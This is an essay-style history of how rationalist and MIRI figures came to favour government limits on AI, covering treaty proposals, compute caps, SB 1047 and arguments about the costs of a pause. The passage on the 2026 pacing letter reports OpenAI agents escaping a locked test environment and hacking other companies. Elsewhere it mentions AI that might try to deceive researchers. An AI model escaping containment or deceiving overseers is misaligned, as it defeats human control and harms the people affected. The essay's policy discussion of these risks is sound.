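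Yudkowsky advised writers not to use current politics to illustrate a point of logic, and suggested Louis XVI if they needed a political example. He complained about a standard puzzle in AI textbooks, which asks whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist, given that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. He thought the puzzle distracts students and may make Republicans feel unwelcome. But he called politics an important subject for individuals to think about rationally, and said he was not telling people to be apolitical.

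The title "Politics is the Mind-Killer" became better known than the advice that came with it. One reader credited the site with a much stronger conclusion in the comment *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk*. The columnist Gene Healy used the slogan to argue that politics makes people worse, in a piece that ran in the Washington Examiner and the libertarian magazine Reason. A LessWrong member noted the piece in *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*. Other members objected. Some took the slogan to apply only to party loyalties, and posts in 2012 and 2019 suggested that the slogan had itself become a mind-killer. In June 2022 somebody asked whether it was possible to write about abortion policy on LessWrong without getting many downvotes.

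The early view of regulation predates the essay by six years, so the essay cannot have caused it. The essay may have helped the view persist, because a community that avoids political subjects has few occasions to reconsider what governments can do. But the evidence for this is anecdotal, and members did discuss political ideas. Some worked on international agreements about AI.

### Treaties and early dissenters

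MIRI itself left some room for such work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argued that a treaty to restrict AI would be difficult to enforce, because AI promised enormous benefits and countries would fear falling behind. The paper gave this as a reason for MIRI to concentrate on friendly AI, but its list of useful research included methods for international cooperation and for avoiding an arms race, which the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. On this point it cited a 2009 talk on arms control by Shulman, then a visiting fellow at MIRI.

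Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that superhuman AI would be so destabilizing that world leaders might cooperate more than usual, according to *Regulation and AI Risk*, a LessWrong wiki page by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell. This runs counter to an argument against treaties from Yudkowsky and his co-authors, who expected the potential gains from AI to discourage countries from cooperating. Both effects seem plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether leaders believe in the danger.

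The other writers in Kaj_Sotala and colleagues' survey disagreed about what governments should do. John McGinnis wanted the state to fund safe AI instead of regulating AI, partly because he feared an arms race and partly because people could do AI research in a garage, while nuclear weapons need large facilities. In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards modeled on those that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. Goertzel and Joel Pitt thought that governments might not act until a striking achievement alarmed them, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Americans in 1957. By then, negotiating a treaty could take longer than building human-level AI.

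### Libertarian and practical reasons

Only one of the reasons *Creating Friendly AI* gives against regulation is plainly libertarian. Near the end of the section on regulation, Yudkowsky offers the ethical principle that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over ..." tends to work badly as a social process. He defends even this principle by its consequences, arguing that the process breaks down as soon as a second person makes the same demand.

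Yudkowsky's low opinion of Congress is harder to classify as libertarian. Libertarians are readier than most people to believe that legislators are incompetent, but this is a factual belief, and many scientists with other politics hold it about their own fields. He mainly complained that officials would not understand AI. He made little use of public choice theory, and regulatory capture played no real part in his argument, although AI companies would have had strong reasons to seek it. A government that learned more about AI would address his main complaint, but the problem of incentives would remain.

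The remaining reasons were practical. Yudkowsky expected computing power to become cheap enough for small groups, and like McGinnis he thought they could work unseen. He also expected some countries to ignore any ban. People did not have to be libertarians to accept these reasons. Hibbard, who wanted aggressive regulation, agreed that no government could stop people from building outlaw AIs as the technology matured.

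Yudkowsky separated the two kinds of reason most clearly in a 2016 interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, when Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky began by saying that one test of libertarianism is whether a person who imagines gaining power thinks first of laws to pass or laws to repeal. He did not count himself "an absolute libertarian", but most of his answer was about freeing up the economy. He said an unemployed person should be able to drive a stranger to work for five dollars without losing benefits or needing a license. He would also make housing easier to build, shorten copyright to 28 years, and replace income taxes with taxes on consumption and land.

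He imagined a large government project for AI. Its researchers would work on an island, be paid as well as staff at the top hedge funds, and not have to publish results that might help others build a dangerous machine. He did not propose a ban, because he could not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He did not object to such a law on grounds of liberty. A fantasy about absolute power is weak evidence of what he would have supported in real politics, but it fits his earlier writing, in which he nearly always rejected restrictions because he expected them to fail.

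The assumptions that hardware was cheap and that research could be hidden amounted to one assumption, because researchers can hide their work only if they don't need a conspicuous amount of equipment. Computers were everywhere in 2016, but that made a ban hopeless only if ordinary computers were enough to build a dangerous AI. Matthew Scherer, whom Kaj_Sotala and colleagues cite for the opposite view, had argued in 2015 that governments might be able to regulate AI because large companies and state bodies were doing more and more of the research. If he was right, the strongest remaining practical objection was that rival states might refuse to take part.

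## Why leading figures turned to government after 2022

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", as MIRI recalled in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. This undercut the early case against regulation, which rested on Yudkowsky's argument that a small, well-funded group was more likely to make superintelligence safe than governments were to stop it. Once he lost hope in the research, politics could become the more promising option even if his opinion of politicians stayed the same. But MIRI spent two more years looking for other plans, and by then two writers who did not speak for it had reopened the question of regulation.

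### Alexander and Grace in 2022

In August 2022, Scott Alexander asked readers of *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (also released as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22*) to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as parts of one "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. He wrote that AI was like that because two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more capable. Yet many safety researchers thought the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to align it, or make it do what people intend.

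Alexander gave two reasons why such people might want regulation. They might trust the government to regulate wisely, or they might at least expect burdensome rules that would "hamstring the industry". His examples of such rules were the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power. Free-market writers often cite both as regulatory failures, but someone who only wants AI to slow down does not need officials who understand it. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that Congress would write unworkable rules, but such rules can stop people from building a technology even if they do nothing to make it safe.

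Alexander also raised objections, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts summarized that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). A campaign would mostly slow American companies, especially the careful ones, and leave the race to others. It would also antagonize friends at the AI companies whose goodwill helped safety. Getting all the world's governments to agree seemed extremely difficult. None of these objections concerns liberty, and Alexander was a critic of libertarianism, which is some evidence that libertarian politics was not the main obstacle.

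Grace complained that people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed coordinating many people as too ambitious. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution, including human cloning and vaccines against strep A, for which American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The list shows that restraint is common, but it is weaker evidence about AI because few of those technologies promised a lasting military advantage to whichever country went ahead.

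Grace answered the arms-race objection with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, so each does better by building, no matter what the other does. Grace then added a chance, p, that building by either player destroys everything both own.

- If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20p and holding back is worth 0, so building pays only when p is below 45 per cent.
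- If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building pays when p is below 90 per cent.

When p is between 45 and 90 per cent, each player should do whatever the other does, so an agreement could hold as long as each could see that the other was keeping it. Grace worked through the case of 50 per cent and warned that she had made up the payoffs, which greatly affect the result. According to Grace, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, and at that level both players would still race. But if each counted extinction as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45 per cent to about 8. In the model, an agreement therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger and how much they care about it.

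Grace thought they could be persuaded. She had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, and a makeup artist and a driver in Santiago had shared her worry. These are only anecdotes, but some of the conversations took place before the pandemic. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before her essay appeared, but she had already been making the argument for months, so public excitement about ChatGPT cannot explain why she took it up.

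In a later post, *We can prevent progress*, Grace asked why anyone would think that funding, costs and regulation could not affect how fast a technology develops. One commenter was confident that the American government could hinder AI with plenty of red tape, but thought a slowdown would be worthwhile only if it did not also slow safety research.

### The TIME essay

An open letter published on 29 March 2023 asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In an essay that TIME published the same day, Yudkowsky explained that he had not signed because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the largest clusters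 of GPUs, the chips that do this work, track every GPU sold, and limit how much computing power anyone could use in training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

The airstrike proposal drew most of the anger, but it also addressed a problem Yudkowsky had raised in 2006, that a strategy requiring everyone's cooperation fails if one party refuses. An alliance willing to use force against outsiders needs only enough powerful members. In a note added two days after publication, he wrote that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible, but that a coalition of nuclear powers could decide to do something "extraordinary".

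He did not expect them to do it. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted that this last resort was available, and that he still expected everyone to die. Soares has explained his own turn to government similarly. He worked on technical research for years partly because he expected government intervention to fail, and he turned to states when the research did not succeed, because they are the tools that exist. He would have preferred a way to make AI companies pay for the risks they impose without coercion, but he doubts that the world could organize this.

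A last resort has to be better than the alternatives, including doing nothing, and this one could start a war over a datacenter. Yudkowsky could accept that danger because he was nearly certain that everyone would die otherwise. Someone who put the risk at 10 per cent would have much more to lose from such a war, and might reasonably support a milder policy.

Yudkowsky reported one encouraging change. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities). He called this response saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

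### MIRI puts policy first

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why the following January. MIRI would now prioritize policy and public communication, to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. That May, Gretta Duleba wrote more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) that MIRI wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI.

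Bourgon attributed the shift to falling hope for a technical solution in time and to a public and policymakers who had been more receptive than MIRI expected. The *TIME* essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. Even so, MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the organization as more hopeful about agreements between governments only "relatively speaking", and Bourgon thought such efforts very unlikely to succeed.

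Shorter timelines mattered less. GPT-4 and its predecessor impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, but Bourgon wrote that MIRI had already thought AGI might be near. When most of its researchers gave timeline estimates in the fall of 2023, the median was nine years.

Some people close to MIRI disputed the pessimism about research. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, thought that research was what MIRI did best and that it should concentrate on work that could support safety standards. She did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years. A commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was insoluble. That is a fair objection to giving up on alignment altogether, but MIRI's claim was that a breakthrough would not arrive before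 companies built superintelligence. Another participant, who defended MIRI's position, admitted that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that alignment would come too late.

### A rule that officials could check

A cap on the computing power used in training comes close to what Yudkowsky demanded of Hibbard in 2003, a single regulation specific enough to enforce. An inspector would need to know only how many operations the training used, not judge whether the design was friendly. That total depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run.

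A leading AI chip of 2024 performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $900 million. The "lone hacker in a basement" whom Yudkowsky feared in 2001 could not buy that many, and a government trying to keep them secret would have to conceal a very large building and its power supply.

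Yudkowsky (2026) built his later proposal around this bottleneck. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he wanted governments to collect the specialized chips in a limited number of datacenters and allow their use only under international supervision. But Bourgon did not list the concentration of chips among the reasons for MIRI's change of strategy. That concentration probably made the new policy feasible rather than prompting it.

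Better algorithms would weaken the cap, because they let developers do more with the same number of chips. The *TIME* essay therefore called for a limit that would fall over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the number of chips would fall from 29,000 to about 900 in five years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025, suggests that international monitoring could begin above eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, worth about $240,000. A small company could own that many, so the argument that the hardware is huge and visible supports the book's threshold much less than it supports a cap on the largest training runs.

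By 2025 the proposal had grown from a few paragraphs in a magazine into draft treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, acknowledges that its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well. MIRI's fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets limits on training and describes how to verify them. It says that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not yet exist.

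The old doubts about officials' competence remained. Bourgon noted that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to continue. Officials could cap computing power without understanding AI, but they would need to understand it very well to know when to lift the cap. Soares proposed avoiding the question by enhancing human intelligence instead, since the risks would be lower and success easier to recognize.

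### Whether only the facts changed

The factual explanation fits Soares well, since he kept his preference for voluntary arrangements but changed his estimate of what research could achieve. It fits Yudkowsky only partly. In 2023 he still thought that restrictive housing laws were wrong, and in 2026 he still counted himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. But he also wrote that as a child he had taken from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke the lesson that all government rests on violence, and that he had since come to see an important difference between unpredictable violence and the force of a law whose penalties people can foresee and avoid. This is a change in political philosophy, and a rights-based libertarian could reject it while agreeing with him about AI.

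His opinion of politicians improved too. People planning a national ban on new datacenters asked for his view, and he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, though he was not sure his advice was the reason. He concluded that politicians sometimes show much better sense than he had learned to expect from "angry libertarian literature" decades before. The episode came too late to explain the *TIME* essay, but it shows that libertarian writing had shaped his expectations of government, even though his published arguments against regulation were mostly practical.

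The public's reaction may also have been less new than it seemed, since nobody in these circles had seriously tested in 2015 whether voters and senators would listen. Grace's conversations suggest that some would have. ChatGPT surely made the danger easier to imagine, so an earlier campaign might still have failed. After 2022, the public's views changed, but the community also became more willing to find out what they were.

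### Halts, limits and tests

People who now want government action disagree about how much. Yudkowsky and MIRI want a worldwide halt. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which has drawn more than 29,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Current AI could stay in use under either plan.

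Alexander came to defend much milder rules. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he argued that these rules would affect the race so little that they might even help the United States. A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarizes his estimates that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training and that the United States had about ten times China's computing power. This answers one of the objections from his 2022 essay, but only for rules that cheap. An American halt would give up the lead unless China stopped as well.

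Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer from the rationalist community, takes a middle position. As he explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), until July 2026 he thought it premature to force every company to slow down, but he wanted governments to require more disclosure and better testing. Any company that failed to meet these requirements would have to pause its most advanced work until it could. He also wanted governments to prepare for a coordinated slowdown while leaving self-driving cars and drug discovery alone.

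In the letter he was writing about, "Pacing the Frontier" (28 July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

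The letter's signers had a new reason for urgency, because their companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that a week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said, "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The signers turned to government because competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, an argument that people of any politics can accept. The letter is therefore better evidence of concern spreading through the industry than of more libertarians making an exception for AI.

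The signers asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They disagreed among themselves, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Soares welcomed the letter as progress but criticized its wording almost clause by clause. He wanted it to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him on the substance but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

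In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and let third parties verify it. Its signers still wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

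## The case for the exception from expected consequences

Consequentialist libertarians oppose most regulation because of its effects, which often include delay. A company that has to hire lawyers, file reports and wait for permits releases fewer products, and releases them later. Libertarians usually consider this harmful, since new technology tends to make people richer and healthier. But if a technology is likely to kill everyone, delaying it is a benefit, and even clumsy rules that do so may be worth having.

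A libertarian on LessWrong made this argument in 2023. It requires only that the rules slow companies down while researchers work on the technical problem, so it can hold even if government tests would miss a dangerous superintelligence. The objection that governments spoil whatever they touch does not refute it, because the argument relies on regulation hindering companies in a familiar way.

The argument does not support every rule, since some could make matters worse. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* predicts that regulators will almost certainly target the wrong things and divert effort from useful safety work, and public choice economists would expect similar results. Some people who share this low opinion of regulators prefer a blunter policy. A commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agreed with Cochrane, a free-market economist,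 that AI regulation would probably work badly, and therefore favored an international pause, which requires less technical skill from officials.

### Mowshowitz and Alexander

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz imagined a single dial that sets how freely people can build houses, generate power, do science and start businesses. He suspected that Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed AI risk because they thought politics could not restrict one technology without turning down the whole dial. Mowshowitz wanted to turn the dial up about as far as it would go, but he wanted a separate dial for AI because AI could kill the people whom progress is meant to benefit.

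If there were only one dial, he would still have turned it up and accepted a real risk that AI would kill everyone, partly because a richer and more hopeful society might make better decisions about AI. So his case for restricting AI depends on governments being able to do it without restricting much else.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 came close to the narrow rule he wanted. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), the bill's safety duties applied only to developers who spent at least $100 million on the computing power to train a model. These developers had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care, the usual common-law standard, to prevent mass casualties or incidents causing at least $500 million in damage. For smaller developers, the bill did nothing except protect some whistleblowers.

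Scott Alexander was skeptical of California's AI bill at first. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), he joked that if the state senate said the sky was blue, he would start to wonder if it was green. Mowshowitz's reading of the bill persuaded him that it was pretty good and that its opponents had misrepresented it.

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), Alexander agreed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the activists who used bureaucracy to obstruct nuclear power did great harm by prolonging the use of fossil fuels. He thought housing rules and ethics reviews of medical research had done similar damage. He made an exception to this view for AI by comparing it to a bet.

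A gambler with $1,000 bets on coin flips at even odds and guesses right 75 per cent of the time. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so staking everything five times in a row leaves an average of about $7,600, but there is a 76 per cent chance of losing it all. Under the Kelly formula, the gambler should stake half the money each time to make it grow fastest in the long run (the formula is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning). Alexander concluded that people should take good bets but avoid staking everything on one. He considered technology an excellent bet, but thought that building something that could destroy the world was staking everything. If humanity tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, it would suffer some accidents and end up rich. With ten technologies like AI and the same odds, its chance of survival would be 1 in 1,024.

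The formula doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Taken literally, it rules out any action that has even the slightest chance of destroying everything, and Alexander pointed out that even the first vaccination had a tiny chance of producing a germ that killed everyone. He was willing to consider short, carefully designed pauses in AI, but he did not want to give it up forever. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but he thought that without AI there was at least an even chance that humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century. A reader checked the links he gave for the second figure and found little support for it.

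By July 2026, he was defending Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), he distinguished the direct harm of a rule from the harm done by enforcing it. For example, a ban on cocaine deprives people who enjoy the drug, and enforcing it brings police raids and cartels. He guessed that registering and inspecting chip factories and datacenters would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, while the price of computing power was falling by 30 per cent a year. He thought the plan's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was a real loss of freedom. He accepted it partly because he feared that an unregulated race would leave one company or government with far too much power.

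### Why there may be no second try

Libertarians trust markets partly because markets correct mistakes. If a company sells a faulty heater, customers go elsewhere, victims sue, and rival companies find out what went wrong. Courts also refine the rules of liability one case at a time. The first victims can suffer terribly, but other people survive to benefit from the lesson. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to learn from the mistake.

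Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer who opposes AI regulation, argued in the comments on his essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that companies look further ahead than politicians do. A retiring farmer has a reason to keep the soil healthy, because worn-out soil would lower the price of the farm. But the farmer would bear that loss personally, while the owners of an AI company would bear only a tiny part of the harm from human extinction, and an investor who sold their shares in alarm would be no safer. Tabarrok accepted that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but he doubted that governments could improve them.

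Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) defends the idea that there will be no second try at artificial superintelligence (ASI). Many of his examples come from engineering. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Mars Observer went silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because leaked fuel vapor had built up in its pipes and exploded. NASA's engineers understood the physics, but they had no way to rehearse eleven months in space.

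Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn from weaker AI. He compares the problem to starting a shoe company, where the founder can redesign the shoe many times but usually gets only one chance at the company. Researchers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and he doubts that the results will hold for AI that is strong enough to do so, since an AI's behavior when it has little power does not show how it would behave with much more.

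Several researchers had already objected to this framing, and a commenter on *Irretrievability* collected their replies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot. Sam Marks thought AI might try to deceive people before it was good at it, which would give researchers some chances to respond. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones, and that the essay could not settle this.

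Another comment pointed out that Germany also had only one try at getting past the Maginot Line, the French border defenses that Yudkowsky uses as his third example, and succeeded. So having only one try does not make failure likely. The case for the exception also needs evidence that controlling a superintelligence is hard, and *Irretrievability* mostly offers analogies.

### When regulation makes things worse

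Even someone who is very pessimistic about AI can have good reason to oppose regulation. In 2023, Drake Thomas gave the example of a person who expects superintelligence in ten years, with a 90 per cent chance that it kills everyone and a 10 per cent chance of a utopia led by a technology executive. Government intervention would delay superintelligence to twenty years and raise the chance that somebody can control it to 20 per cent, but if somebody can, there is a 75 per cent chance of an authoritarian dystopia. Intervention would therefore lower the chance of a good outcome from 10 per cent to 5 per cent (0.20 × 0.25).

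Let g be the chance of a good outcome without intervention, a the chance of a controllable AI with intervention, and d the chance that a controllable AI then leads to dystopia. Intervention raises the chance of a good outcome if a(1 − d) is greater than g, or equivalently if d is less than 1 − g/a. In Thomas's example, the break-even value of d is 1 − 0.10/0.20, or 50 per cent.

This example treats dystopia as being as bad as extinction. If a dystopia were worth a third as much as a utopia, and extinction were worth nothing, a 75 per cent chance of dystopia would leave the two policies equal. A commenter on Tabarrok thought a stagnant totalitarian state would be worse than extinction, in which case the acceptable risk of dystopia is below 50 per cent. The example also ignores the ten extra years that people would live before an AI killed them.

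The example also assumes that unregulated AI never leads to dystopia if somebody can control it. Wei Dai, who had been on the Extropian list, doubted this. His parents had lived under totalitarianism, and he supported a pause partly because he thought AGI made it more likely. If half of the good outcomes in the unregulated case were really dystopias, g would fall to 5 per cent and the break-even point would rise to 75 per cent, the same as the risk in the example.

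People who are less worried about AI should tolerate much less risk of dystopia. The table applies the same formula to four estimates of the danger, assuming that no unregulated outcome is a dystopia.

| Risk of AI catastrophe without regulation | Acceptable dystopia risk if regulation removes the danger | Acceptable dystopia risk if regulation halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% |
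| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% |

In the same comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that people who put the risk at 10 per cent used to be natural allies of people who put it above 80 per cent, but he doubted that they still were. He thought the regulation the second group wanted had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe.

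Ngo also repeated an argument from the researcher Scott Garrabrant that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so its best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case drastic action could ruin a good future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, answered that the same reasoning would rule out surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Garrabrant's advice is sound if regulation cannot help when the danger is real, but if it can, as Kokotajlo believed, doing nothing is also risky.

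### The price of a year's delay

Kokotajlo and another commenter, Matthew Barnett, also discussed the harm a pause would do even with no risk of dystopia. Barnett gave a lot of weight to people alive today, many of whom might die waiting for treatments that a good AI could discover. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 per cent of the world's population, or roughly 55 million people, died each year. If a safe superintelligence could have saved them all, a one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

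Kokotajlo accepted that figure for people who mainly care about the present generation. He guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would bring half the benefit of a ten-year pause and improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points, about fourteen times the bar. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 per cent, so he could hardly expect a gain that large. He thought a pause might plausibly clear the bar but was skeptical of the explanations he had heard for how it would make AI safer.

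About 0.7 per cent of people die each year, so for a person who puts the risk at 10 per cent, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk only to 9.3 per cent to be justified. A ten-year pause is much harder to justify, because about 6.8 per cent of people would die in that time and the pause would have to remove more than two thirds of the risk.

The bar is probably too high for the population as a whole, because even a very capable AI would not prevent every death in its first year, and delaying an AI that would have killed everyone causes no extra deaths. If AI prevented half of all deaths and had a 90 per cent chance of turning out well, the bar would be about 0.3 points. The bar is much higher for the old and the sick. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year would need a gain of about ten points. Kokotajlo thought his estimate justified a pause even for the sake of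 an elderly relative with cancer.

Counting future generations lowers the bar for delay nearly to zero, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a year's delay would hardly affect them. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends ignoring the distant future, on the grounds that nobody can predict such remote effects and people rarely try to when they debate housing or medicine. That is reasonable for most policies, whose effects fade or become impossible to trace. But the main long-term effect of extinction is easy to predict, even if its probability is not.

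The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. Stopping chip production for a year in 2003 would have done almost nothing for safety, because hardly anyone was working on it and there was no advanced AI to study. A pause that only stops large training runs might let companies stockpile chips and then advance suddenly when it ends. Kokotajlo's estimate is for a pause at the most useful moment, which governments might not recognize.

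### Why libertarian advocates are so pessimistic

The libertarian who made the 2023 argument had noticed that, among acquaintances who wanted AI regulation, the libertarians tended to be more pessimistic than the others. A commenter explained this as Berkson's bias, a misleading pattern that can appear when people enter a group for either of two reasons. In this case, people may want AI regulation because they are comfortable with regulation or because they are frightened of AI. Libertarians are rarely comfortable with regulation, so those who want it for AI are mostly very frightened.

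For example, suppose there are 1,000 libertarians and 1,000 other people, and in both groups estimates of the risk are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The others support strict limits if they put the risk above 20 per cent, libertarians only if they put it above 60 per cent. Then 800 of the others support limits, with an average estimate of 60 per cent, and 400 libertarians do, with an average of 80 per cent. The libertarian supporters look much more pessimistic, even though the two groups as a whole have identical views of the risk.

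Support from some libertarians is therefore weak evidence that AI should be limited. If opinions vary widely, any large group of libertarians will include some who are worried enough to make an exception. Support from most libertarians who had studied the question would be stronger evidence, but no survey has measured how many of them favor limits.

Supporting a milder policy requires less pessimism about AI. Alexander put the risk at 20 per cent and supported SB 1047. Dean Ball disputed Mowshowitz's reading of that bill, but wrote in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that he favored requiring developers of the most advanced models to report on them. A worldwide halt has far greater downsides than either policy, so libertarians who support a halt should be the most pessimistic.

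### Viruses and other technologies

Alexander admitted that opponents of almost any technology can claim it is a special case. If the argument for limiting AI also justified limits on most other inventions, a libertarian who accepted it would have to give up most of their libertarianism.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky sorts products by whom they can kill. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave it to them and the company. If it endangers people nearby, like cigarette smoke, cities and countries can try different laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the world, it is a matter for treaties. Superintelligence belongs in the last group, as does research that makes viruses more contagious or deadly.

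There is a case for limiting the riskiest virus research even if it could never cause extinction. Suppose such research has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people. It would then cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year, and would have to save more lives than that to be worthwhile. If the real numbers are close to these, a consequentialist libertarian who makes an exception for AI should probably make one here too. This exception would be smaller, since banning a few kinds of experiment would leave most of medicine unaffected.

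Nuclear power does not qualify for the exception. Alexander guessed that building it at full speed might have caused one or two more disasters like Chernobyl, but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. Those disasters would have been dreadful, but humanity would have survived them and built safer reactors.

Genetic engineering is a harder case. A reader of *Irretrievability* asked whether humanity would also get only one try with genetically engineered people who were much smarter than everyone else and turned out to be psychopaths. Yudkowsky replied that it might, but that he considered this kind of problem significantly easier than AI. He and Soares want to enhance human intelligence so that somebody can solve the AI problem, and they could not support that if having only one try were enough to rule a technology out. Their position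 therefore depends on how likely they think each technology is to go wrong. Anti-nuclear campaigners in the 1970s were also sure they were preventing a catastrophe, so a libertarian has good reason to ask what such an estimate is based on before making an exception.

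## The claim that stopping dangerous AI needs no exception to libertarian principle

Some people who want limits on AI deny that they are making an exception to libertarian principle. They argue that libertarians have always allowed self-defense, and that a company building superintelligence without knowing how to control it is risking everyone's lives. If imposing that risk violates rights, even a libertarian who ignores consequences can object to it. Nate Soares made this case in 2023, and Yudkowsky made a related one in 2026.

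### Apocalypse insurance

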